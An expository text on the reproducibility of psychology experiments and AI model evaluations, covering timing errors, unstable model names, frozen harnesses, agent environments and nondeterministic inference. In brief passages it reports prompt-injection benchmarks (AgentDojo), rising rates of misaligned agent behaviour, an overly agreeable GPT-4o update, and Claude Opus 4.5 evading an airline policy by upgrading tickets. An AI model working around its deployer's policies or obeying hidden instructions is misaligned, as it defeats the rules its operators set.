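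The constant part of a computer's timing delay does not cancel out when comparing people on different computers. If one computer adds 30 milliseconds and another adds 100, two equally fast participants will appear to differ by 70. The variable part never cancels exactly, but averaging over trials reduces its effect. If it has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds and each condition has 100 trials, it adds an error of about 1.4 milliseconds to the difference between the two conditions' averages.

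To measure both delays, Reimers and Stewart used a device in place of a participant. They attached its light sensor to the screen of each of 19 Windows computers and wired its other end to a keyboard. When a white square appeared, the device triggered the space bar after a fixed time, such as 300 milliseconds. They then compared this time with the one that a Flash or JavaScript program had recorded.

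Every computer recorded times that were roughly 30 to 100 milliseconds too long. Repeated measurements on one computer were much more consistent, usually with a standard deviation of about 10 milliseconds. Flash and JavaScript performed similarly.

The researchers then simulated an experiment with an average effect of 50 milliseconds. With perfect timing, a comparison between two groups needed about 62 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and with realistic timing errors it needed seven more. When the same people took part in both conditions, the errors made practically no difference.

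Comparisons over time are less reliable. In the first part of the study, computers with Windows 7 recorded times 30 to 40 milliseconds longer than older ones with Windows XP. Reimers and Stewart could not tell how much of this came from Windows and how much from the hardware. Either way, a team that repeated an unchanged experiment after its participants had bought new computers might conclude that people had become slower. Reimers and Stewart warn against long-term comparisons for this reason.

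*The timing mega-study* (Bridges, Pitiot and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar test on ten software packages, with over 110,000 trials. For the five packages that run in a browser, the delay in recorded response times had a standard deviation below 10 milliseconds in every combination of browser and operating system. The average delay differed much more between these combinations. With the same version of jsPsych, it ranged from 15 milliseconds in one Windows browser to 54 milliseconds in Firefox on a Mac.

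The team also found two cases in which an operating system update had affected experiments that researchers had not changed. From version 10.13, Apple's macOS showed images one screen refresh late, about 17 milliseconds on a typical screen, and users could not turn this off. An update to Windows 10 made the laboratory package E-Prime freeze or report an error until users changed a display setting. Another package, Testable, had no version numbers, so the team could record only the dates of its tests, and a later researcher cannot request the version that ran on, for example, 23 October 2019.

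Bridges's team used a button box that responds faster than a normal keyboard. Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues (2020), in *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices*, wanted conditions closer to those in a participant's home, so they had a mechanical finger press the keys of two desktop computers and two laptops. The average delay ranged from 71 milliseconds for lab.js to 87 milliseconds for jsPsych. The platform made more difference than the computer, whereas Reimers and Stewart had found the largest differences between computers. The newer study tested only four machines, so it could easily have missed some of that variation.

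Each 2020 team had a stake in the software that had the most consistent response times in its own tests. Bridges's team develops PsychoPy, and three of the other study's four authors worked for the company behind Gorilla. The two studies used different versions of PsychoPy and different equipment, so their rankings do not necessarily conflict. Both teams agree on the more important point that researchers should compare conditions within the same person and computer.

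That advice does not help with experiments that show an image very briefly. Reimers and Stewart found that images typically stayed on screen for about 5 to 25 milliseconds too long. This hardly matters for an image shown for several seconds, but it could let people notice a 50-millisecond image that they were not supposed to notice. In the tests by Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, an image meant to last a single screen refresh occasionally did not appear at all.

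Freezing a study also preserves any faults in its software. The version of PsychoPy that Anwyl-Irvine's team tested would not run in Microsoft's Edge browser on their computers. The developers later fixed this and, according to Bridges and colleagues, greatly improved the timing of online experiments in version 2020.1. An experiment frozen before these changes would have neither. A researcher could rebuild it with the newer version, but its response times might then differ from the originals because of the software rather than the participants.

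## What freezing can hold fixed when the subject is a model

A frozen experiment can stop working when browsers or operating systems change. A frozen evaluation of a hosted model can also go wrong when the provider changes the model, even if all the evaluator's files still work.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give a formal account of this problem, starting from software security. A public warning about a software flaw lists the affected versions, and a firmware audit gives the file's hash, so anyone can check later whether the finding applies to their copy. The name of a hosted model doesn't provide enough information for this check.

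### Bound and unbound claims

Let *I* be a set of identifiers, such as model names, and *S* the set of possible system configurations. A configuration includes everything that may materially affect the tested behaviour: weights, system prompts, safety filters, tools, settings, serving software, hardware and request routing. Ristea and Mavroudis then define three terms.

- A *resolution* is a mapping *r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}. It takes an identifier *i* to the configuration that a user reaches through it, or to ⊥ if the identifier leads nowhere.
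- *Referential stability* is relative to a context *C*, such as a period, a region or a group of users. The relation stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every observation *c* in *C*.
- A claim about the system named *i*, for use in context *C*, is *bound* if stable(*r*, *i*, *C*) holds and *r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥. Otherwise it is *unbound*.

The claim that `gpt-4o` complies with 92.4 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts is unbound if *C* is every request from 2024 to 2026, because OpenAI moved that alias from one snapshot to another. A dated snapshot name is a better identifier, but it resolves to ⊥ once OpenAI retires the snapshot. The name is then stable because it resolves to ⊥ every time, which is why the definition of a bound claim needs its second condition.

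A claim about a named model may stop holding when the model is updated. Ristea and Mavroudis cite an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable and that OpenAI reversed within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

Any safety claim about a named system asserts both that the evaluator found a certain behaviour in some configuration and that people who use the same name later will reach that configuration. If the name isn't bound to the configuration, the claim may be true of the system the evaluator tested, but nobody can use the name to find that system again.

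A frozen harness helps readers check what an evaluation claims about a model, but not which model the claim refers to, because the harness identifies the model and any hosted judge only by name.

Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a failed re-run on an unstable endpoint cannot show that the original claim was wrong. The re-run still measures how the system behaves now, which may matter more to a current user than whether a figure from 2024 was correct.

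Ristea and Mavroudis count a reference as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they set no threshold for a material difference. If any change of hardware or software is material, probably no large hosted service is stable for long. They tracked the configuration labels that OpenAI attaches to its responses, and even the steadiest dated snapshot returned 37 different labels in two months. If only changes in behaviour are material, the threshold has to depend on the claim. A server update that alters one answer in 200 would not matter for the claim that a model refuses about nine harmful requests in ten, but it would matter for an exact re-run.

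### Participants and models

These definitions also show where the analogy with online experiments fails. An experiment platform fixes the apparatus and lets the participants change. When reVISit's developers repeated the study of how well people see correlation in charts, they recruited new participants because the claim was about people in general. The original participants were only a sample, so finding them again would have added little.

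A safety evaluation usually makes a claim about one named model, so testing a different model cannot confirm the result. In this respect it resembles a driving test more than a perception experiment, which researchers can repeat with new participants. The prompts are the part that resembles a sample, since an evaluator can replace them and still test the same general claim about the model.

A test is easier to repeat on a model than on a person, who may remember it from the first time. A model with fixed weights and no memory between sessions starts every session fresh, so someone who has the weights and the serving software can attempt an almost exact re-run.

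One reply to the driving-test comparison is that many safety claims are about classes of models. Researchers can replicate these claims on successor models, just as psychologists replicate a finding with new participants.

| Claim | Subject | Would a test on a successor bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse some harmless ones | A class of models | Yes |
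| A certain way of disguising a request gets past most chat models | A class of models | Yes, as one more case |
| Newer models are safer than the ones they replace | A series of models | Yes, if the older model is tested in the same way |
| Model A refuses 94 per cent of these prompts | One configuration | No |
| Model A refuses more often than model B | Two configurations | No |
| Model A is safe enough to release | One configuration and its intended use | No |

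The first three claims are common in academic work. Developers and regulators usually need the last three before making a decision about a particular system.

The evidence is mixed on how far a result carries over to related models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families. It concludes that one snapshot is reasonably representative of models with the same kind of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model responds). But it compares only a few generations of each family, and its results fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07 and p = 0.14). It also leaves open whether the pattern will hold for future generations.

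*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, with the same panel of four judges. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell in five of the newer models and rose in four. The largest increases were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that Google's open-weight Gemma models did not improve steadily either, and that prompts that defeated one generation rarely worked on another.

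The two positions are partly compatible, since models in a family could refuse typical prompts at similar rates but behave differently as agents or under attack. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of common errors in security research on language models, warns against extending a finding from one model to a whole class without testing more of its members. A safety claim about a class therefore requires a sample of models, as in research on people. A frozen test helps because researchers can give exactly the same items to each new model.

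### What a static evaluation page could contain

For a refusal test, the published folder might look like this:

```text
refusal-test-v1.0.0/
├── index.html           the page that a reader opens
├── assets/              the viewer's code and styles
├── specification.json   prompt format, order, model name, settings
├── items.jsonl          the test prompts
├── harness/             the code that sends them, with pinned packages
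├── scoring/             scoring code and the judge's criteria
├── transcripts/         exact inputs and outputs, dates, verdicts
└── hashes.txt           a SHA-256 hash of every other file
```

A reader could filter the transcripts by verdict, open one and check whether the judge had classified it correctly. Simple scoring code could run in the browser and recompute the refusal rate from the saved answers. For any items too hazardous to publish, the folder could give hashes instead of the text.

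Anyone who can edit the transcripts on the website can also edit the hash list, `hashes.txt`, to match. If the evaluator prints the hash of that list in the paper, or deposits it in an independent archive, a reader can detect both changes.

Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can already produce part of such a page. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* guide gives the command:

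```bash
inspect view bundle --log-dir logs --output-dir logs-www
```

The command creates a folder with the viewer, its supporting files and the logs, which the evaluator can upload to GitHub Pages or another static host. *inspect-bundle*, published by SaylorTwift, a staff member at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is only 11.4 MB, but the logs of long agent tests can reach several gigabytes. Evaluators can also link from a chart to the individual answers behind it, as Meridian Labs explains in the documentation for its charting tool. reVISit similarly links from a figure to a participant's trial.

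According to UK AISI's *Log Files* guide, each log contains the task, the model's name, the settings, the overall results and every sample with its input, output and score. If somebody corrects a score, the log keeps the old score and records who changed it and why. The correction also changes the file's hash, so the evaluator should publish the corrected log as a new version.

Some of Inspect's defaults suit everyday work better than preservation. By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. The raw responses can include details about the provider's system that the rest of the log omits, so an evaluator who wants them has to switch on full logging before the run. The default log format is binary, and a JSON copy would be easier to read without Inspect. The viewer also needs a host that can send part of a file on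 request. Most hosts can, but Python's built-in web server, which a later reader might well try first, cannot.

The bundle contains the viewer and the logs, so the evaluator has to add the harness and scoring code separately. Inspect can also export a log's settings to a file and rerun the test from it. UK AISI describes this as reproducing the run, but the file identifies a hosted model only by name, so Inspect will send the same request to whatever the provider now serves under that name.

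### Secret keys and cross-origin rules

It would be convenient if the page also had a button that ran the test again. For a hosted model, this raises two problems.

The first is payment. Providers identify customers by an API key, a secret code that the harness sends with each request. A static site cannot hide the key, because the browser downloads everything the page uses and visitors can read it. Anyone who copied the key could run up charges on the evaluator's account. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers never to put a key in code that runs in a browser and to send requests through their own server instead. That server would need the maintenance that a static site avoids.

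The second problem is a security rule in the browser. An origin is a site's protocol, host name and port, so the evaluator's page and the provider's endpoint have different origins. As MDN's *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)* guide explains, a script may read a response from another origin only if the server there sends a header that allows it. For many requests, including those that send JSON or an authorisation header, the browser first sends a "preflight" request to check whether the server allows the real one. If the server does not, the browser never sends the real request. The script receives the same error for a blocked request as for a broken connection. An ordinary harness runs outside the browser, so this restriction does not apply to it.

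Some providers permit web pages to call their models directly from a browser. The programmer Willison (2024) reported in *Claude’s API now supports CORS requests, enabling client-side applications* that Anthropic began to permit this in August 2024, for requests with a header named `anthropic-dangerous-direct-browser-access`. According to Anthropic's *TypeScript SDK* documentation, the company's code library still blocks browser use by default, and customers with certain data-protection arrangements cannot use it from a browser at all. An evaluation page that relies on a provider's permission will stop working if the provider withdraws it.

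Willison suggests letting readers supply their own keys. His *CORS Chat*, a small web page for talking to models, asks for a key when it needs one and stores it only in that browser. An evaluation page could do the same, and each reader would then pay for their own re-run. Readers would have to trust the page not to send the key elsewhere, but they could limit the risk with a temporary key and a low spending limit, both of which OpenAI offers.

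The safest option is to leave out the button and show only saved answers. The page then needs no key and no permission from the provider, and it keeps working after the provider retires the model. Readers can use it to re-analyze those answers, but not to re-run the evaluation.

### Models that run in the browser

A page can let readers re-run the model itself if the model is small and has open weights. *WebLLM* (Ruan, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this without a server program. Software first converts the model into a set of weights and a compiled library of the calculations it needs. The browser downloads both and runs the model on the reader's graphics processor through a standard interface called WebGPU. To freeze the page, the evaluator would keep fixed copies of the weights and library and publish their hashes.

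Ruan and colleagues used WebLLM to run an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on a powerful Apple laptop, where it produced about 41 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, 250 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 20 minutes. They used weights compressed to four bits each, so a safety test run this way would measure the compressed model, and any claim about the original weights would need a separate test.

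Other devices are more limited. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar tool with ten models on 16 devices. Most of the model files were between about 0.2 and 3 GB, and not every model ran on every device. On iPhones, for instance, Safari allowed each tab less than 500 MB of memory. Speed also depended on the browser. On one Apple computer, the same small Llama model produced about 52 tokens per second in Chrome and about one in Firefox.

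Even with identical weights, a model's answers may depend on the reader's hardware. While developing their tool, Levine and colleagues found that adding numbers at lower precision made some models, including Qwen2.5, produce incoherent text on Apple processors. They switched to higher precision, but say that handling such differences in WebGPU "is not a solved problem". In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, a hash binds a claim to the weights, and the evaluator still has to record the rest of the configuration.

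In-browser models are therefore good for demonstrating a test, evaluating small models and perhaps serving as a fixed judge, but they cannot substitute for a large hosted model. *Chasing Shadows* criticises researchers who extend results from small open models to large proprietary ones.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator sends 500 harmful prompts to a hosted model in March and publishes the harness, the transcripts and an open-weight judge. In September, a reader runs the same harness and judge with the same model name.

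| | September: refused | September: complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: refused | 440 | 30 | 470 |
| March: complied | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 450 | 50 | 500 |

The refusal rate has fallen from 94 to 90 per cent. To judge whether chance could explain this, the reader can use McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results. The 460 prompts with the same verdict in both months say nothing about the direction of change, so the test uses only the other 40. If the system had not changed, an answer that differed between the runs would be equally likely to have moved in either direction, giving about 20 each way. With *b* changes from refusal to compliance and *c* the other way, the statistic is

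(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / 40 = 10.

With one degree of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.002, meaning that a split at least this uneven would occur about twice in a thousand comparisons if nothing had changed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is about 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

The saved transcripts make this test possible. With only the two totals, the reader would have to treat the runs as independent samples, and the p-value would be about 0.02. Both calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If the evaluator had made the 500 prompts by rewording 50 originals, a single change in the model could flip ten answers at once, and the p-value would be too small.

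Freezing the harness and judge removes some explanations for the fall but leaves others.

| Possible cause | Status | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts, order or format | Ruled out | Compare hashes |
| Different settings in the request | Ruled out for settings that the harness sends | Compare the logged requests |
| Changed scoring code or judge | Ruled out if the judge runs on the same software and hardware | Score the March answers again |
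| Random variation between runs | Unlikely to explain the whole fall | Repeat the run several times |
| An unusual March run | Possible | Ask whether the evaluator saved other runs |
| New weights behind the same name | Possible | Ask the provider |
| A new system prompt, filter or default setting | Possible | Ask the provider |
| New hardware, serving software or numerical precision | Possible | Ask the provider |
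| Different service for the reader's account or region | Possible | Repeat the test from another account or region |

The check on the judge takes little effort and is worth doing first. If the judge again counts 470 refusals among the March answers, a change in the judge did not cause the fall. A hosted judge might give a different count, and the reader would then have to score both sets of answers with the same judge before comparing them.

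Running the test twice in March would have helped the evaluator estimate random variation. If those two runs had differed on 20 prompts, ten in each direction, the ten changes towards refusal in September would look like ordinary variation, as would about ten of the 30 changes towards compliance. That would leave a net shift of about 20 prompts towards compliance to explain.

An unchanged judge can still mislabel a new style of answer. The September system might decline a request and then offer a safer alternative, which the judge counts as compliance because the answer contains advice. Readers can check for this by going through the 40 pairs of answers that changed. If most of the 30 new "compliant" answers contain nothing harmful, the fall in the refusal rate is real but does not mean the system has become more dangerous.

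If the answers are harmful, the reader can conclude that the system behind the name refused these prompts less often in September than in March. They cannot conclude that the model itself changed, because removing a filter could have had the same effect. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, makes this objection to earlier work that compared whole platforms, because researchers who measure a model together with other components cannot attribute a change to the model alone.

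## How evaluation harnesses change

Both runs in that example used the same copy of the harness. An evaluator who installs the current version six months later will often get different code, because maintainers fix bugs, reword prompts and add support for new models. The datasets, packages and endpoints that a harness relies on also change.

### Version numbers for tasks

lm-eval, the harness that Biderman and colleagues maintain, gives each task a version number and prints it next to the score. The maintainers are supposed to raise the number whenever they make a breaking change to the task, and a bug fix that alters scores counts as one. If one paper reports version 1 of a task and another reports version 2, readers know that the two scores may not be comparable. But the new version normally replaces the old one, so anyone who wants to run version 1 again has to install an older copy of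 lm-eval.

AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other data can hijack an agent. Its current package includes older versions of its tasks, and users choose a version when they start a run. The maintainers can therefore correct a task without removing the original, although both versions run on the same updated agent code. In Inspect, the UK AISI's harness, whoever writes a task sets its version number, and Inspect copies that number into the log.

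A task's version number does not track everything that can affect its results. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which lm-eval users ran TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, on the model Llama-2-7B through two different backends, the parts of the harness that load and run a model. One backend scored 0.615 and the other 0.070 because they handled tokens and text generation differently. The task was the same in both runs, so its version number would have been the same too. Changes outside the harness can also stop a task from working. One of lm-eval's legal datasets became unavailable after a configuration change on Hugging Face, although nobody had changed lm-eval's code.

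### What users report

To see where harnesses cause trouble, Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 GitHub issues (bug reports, questions and requests posted by users) from 57 harnesses. They used a language model, which they had checked against their own labels, to identify the 16,560 issues that affected the running of evaluations and to sort them by stage and cause.

The largest share of issues, 41.4 per cent, concerned the stage in which a harness connects to models, datasets and judges. Of the issues about preparing a model, 48.5 per cent involved remote APIs, such as failed logins, changed endpoints or providers' limits on the number of requests. Of the installation issues, 36.2 per cent came from incompatible environments or broken external dependencies.

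The 41.4 per cent does not measure change, because missing features and poor documentation caused about 60 per cent of the issues in that stage, and a harness can have both problems on the day it is released. Across all stages, changes or failures in outside software or services caused 7.6 per cent of the issues, or about 1,250. The study covered only harnesses active in the previous 12 months, so it cannot show how abandoned ones fare.

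The counts also don't measure how far scores moved. An unclear installation guide and a faulty metric each count as one issue, but users are less likely to notice the faulty metric because the harness still prints a number. Because of a bug, lm-eval once gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores on a set of summarisation tasks. A user found the bug only after comparing the scores with those in a published paper. An error of three points might have gone unnoticed for years, particularly since only five of the 57 harnesses can alert users when a score drops between runs.

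Another of the study's examples comes from BBQ, a test of social bias in which the correct answer is often that the text does not give enough information. lm-eval's code identified these "unknown" answers by fixed positions in a list. When someone ran the task on a dataset where the answers were distributed differently, the code misclassified more than 8,000 answers without reporting an error.

### How far the setup moves a score

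Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a test with 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Each used a different prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the open-weight model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, a difference of about 12 questions. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied by a similar amount.

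Agents are much more sensitive to their setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing the scaffold (another name for the agent harness) made a difference of up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. The API can matter too. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through MiniMax's own API than through a widely used generic one. MiniMax has an interest in that comparison, but Epoch AI's own tests also found differences between providers.

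Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open-weight models through different providers and averaged four runs for each. Every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers cut answers off before the maximum length they advertised, and others returned empty answers. The reasoning-effort setting did not reach Amazon's service correctly through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three effort levels.

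Part of this variation reflects how reliable each provider was on the day of the test. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several attempts, which it does not normally do for its published scores. Providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and they tend to fix serving bugs over time. Someone who tests a model soon after release could therefore get a higher score a month later with the same frozen harness and the same weights.

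### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that this required a special adapter. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the 100 per cent score without naming the setup.

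ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, had introduced the two harnesses in September with GPT-6 Astra, the model's predecessor. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. At low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, at 17.5 against 98.0 per cent.

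According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its provider built for it. The two scores can lead readers to different conclusions. From GPT-6 to GPT-6.2, Astra improved by 7.6 percentage points on the Standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter, where it had almost no room left to improve.

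The dispute that preceded the adapter shows how much one model's score can depend on the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the test's public games with the official harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep the comparison fair.

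Zeng, Wang and colleagues then reached 95.35 per cent on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol (*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happens in the game. Some of the gain may come from how they scored the games, because they reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. If a game's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, keeping the better of two runs with the same expected score adds nearly 6 points on average, which is far too little to explain the rise from 13.3 per cent.

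ARC-AGI-3 measures ability rather than safety, but many safety evaluations also measure ability, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. A model could score low on such a test because the harness discarded information the model needed. A developer that relied on that score might release a model that users could make much more capable with a better harness.

The adapter is also harder to freeze than the Standard harness. OpenAI preserves reasoning between requests, but ARC Prize cannot see that reasoning, so a transcript cannot include it. ARC Prize can publish its adapter code, but a re-run would work only while OpenAI continued to offer this feature in the same form.

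### Saved environments for agents

An agent's environment can change even if the harness does not. An agent that searches the live web finds different pages from one month to the next, and one that installs a package may get whatever version the package server offers that day. An agent may also find the answers online. Epoch AI warns that it may come across the original test or a site that has copied parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

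For programming tasks, the usual remedy is to run the agent in a container and keep the finished image, as with old research code. If the agent can install more software during the test, the evaluator also has to save those packages or block the downloads.

Even with a container image, the machine that runs it can affect the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, for its November 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4.5. Tight resource limits made up to 13 per cent of results unreliable, mostly because containers ran out of memory. Anthropic doubled the limits for every model when it met such failures, which reduced infrastructure errors to below 1 per cent. Repeating the test therefore requires knowing the memory limits as well as the image.

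Evaluators can test web research on a saved collection of pages instead of the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) does this for BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of whether agents can find obscure information online. Its collection contains documents that support the right answers and others chosen to be misleadingly similar. Anthropic used the collection to test Claude Opus 4.5 and describes it as a fixed index of about 100,000 human-verified web documents.

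An agent's score on a fixed set of documents depends on how it searches and reads them. In the benchmark's results on Hugging Face, OpenAI's o3 answered about half the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that ranks documents by matching words, and did about 15 percentage points better with a newer search tool based on a language model. Anthropic also used the newer search model, but with an internal search system whose performance was "similar but not identical". In some runs, it also let Claude open whole documents, because agents in ordinary use can open the pages they find. The standard setup shows only excerpts, and this difference changed the scores.

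Testing an agent on a saved collection of web pages makes results easier to compare but makes the test less like real use. Such a collection would suit a test of whether the agent follows malicious instructions on known pages, but it could not show how the agent handles attacks that appeared after the pages were saved.

### What a frozen copy stops and what it costs

| Source of change | Does a frozen copy stop it? | Cost of freezing |
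|---|---|---|
| Prompts, task definitions and scoring code | Yes | Known bugs stay in the test |
| Datasets | Yes, if the copy includes the data | Wrong reference answers stay too |
| Outside packages | Yes, if the copy includes the finished container image | No security fixes, and possible trouble on newer machines |
| Websites and package servers | Yes, if the agent can reach only saved copies | The test becomes less like real use |
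| Search tools and simulated users | Only if the evaluator can keep the software or weights behind them | Newer tools may give a better idea of what an agent can do |
| The provider's API and serving system | No | Old code may not support a new model or feature |

Only 12 of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied offer a ready-made container image. Evaluators who use the others have to build and save their own.

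Freezing a harness causes the most trouble when a test has to cover new models. A harness built before providers offered retained reasoning would still run on a newer model, but it might measure little of what that model can do, and an old limit on answer length could cut off some of the model's answers. ARC Prize dealt with this by adding a second harness and keeping the first. Its Standard scores can remain comparable with one another, and the adapter can change with what providers offer, as long as ARC Prize states which harness produced each published score.

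Bugs are harder to deal with, because fixing one can change which model scores higher. τ²-bench, from the company Sierra, uses simulated customers to test whether a customer-service agent follows company policy. Its airline policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes got around this by first upgrading the customer to a class that allows changes, and the test marked the answer wrong because only a refusal counted as correct. Anthropic corrected this and other problems in the tasks and grading, and submitted the fixes to the test's developers.

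| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 was seven points ahead of Opus 4.1 on the original tasks and half a point behind on the corrected ones. A frozen copy of the original would have preserved a ranking that depended on faults in the test. But Anthropic wrote the corrections, and its newest model gained the most from them, so outsiders have good reason to want both versions and the transcripts. Opus 4.5's score on the original tasks is also slightly uncertain, since a footnote in the same system card gives it as 67.9 per cent.

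The table also shows how to separate a change in the test from a change in the model. Someone who compared Opus 4.1 on the original tasks with Opus 4.5 on the corrected ones would see a rise of 24.8 points, most of it due to the correction. The correction alone raised Opus 4.1 by 14.9 points, which leaves 9.9 for the newer model. If the model is changed first, Opus 4.5 gains 7.1 points on the original tasks and the correction then adds 17.7.

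This calculation requires at least one of the models to have a score on both versions. If a correction affects only the scoring, an evaluator can get the second score by regrading saved transcripts. Anthropic did this with GPT-5's published answers on BrowseComp-Plus, using a new grading prompt, and the score rose from 70.12 to 72.89 per cent. The airline corrections also changed the setup of some tasks, so Anthropic needed working copies of its older models, not just transcripts.

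## Repeated queries to the same model name

A frozen harness can send the same request to the same model name many times and get different answers, either because an unchanged system varies by chance or because the provider has changed something. An evaluator needs to know how much answers vary by chance before they can recognise drift, meaning a change in behaviour or results behind an unchanged name.

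### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Identical requests can return different text even at temperature zero, where the text ought to be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so one early difference can lead to many later ones.

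The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

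Rounding would not make results vary if the additions always happened in the same order, and a graphics processor that repeats one matrix multiplication gives identical results every time. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums partly according to the batch's size. When there are few requests, for example, it may split one long sum among several processor cores to keep them all busy. The number of other users can therefore change the order of the additions used to compute each answer. The server would repeat its answers if every user sent the same requests again at the same moment, but a single user cannot arrange that.

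These rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of a model's answers diverged at a single word, "know" in one and "have" in the other. The probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 per cent in the first run, and 46.64 and 46.65 per cent in the second.

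Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation with batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant one adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the kernels increased the time to generate 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42.

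### How far chance variation moves a score

The text of a model's responses can vary a lot while its score barely changes. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen3 model the same 1,319 maths problems at three levels of server load, from eight problems at a time to all of them at once. The text changed on 790 problems (60 per cent) and the final answer on 33 (2.5 per cent). Accuracy stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent, because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

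Scores are less stable on tests that have few problems and require long reasoning. Yuan's team ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was about 9 percentage points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, but only 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Nine points on AIME'24 is a little under three problems. Reasoning models also write thousands of tokens per answer, so near-ties between candidate tokens have many chances to occur.

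When Yuan and colleagues repeated the calculations with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits than the usual 16-bit ones, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise, they advise doing several runs at a higher temperature and reporting the average with error bars.

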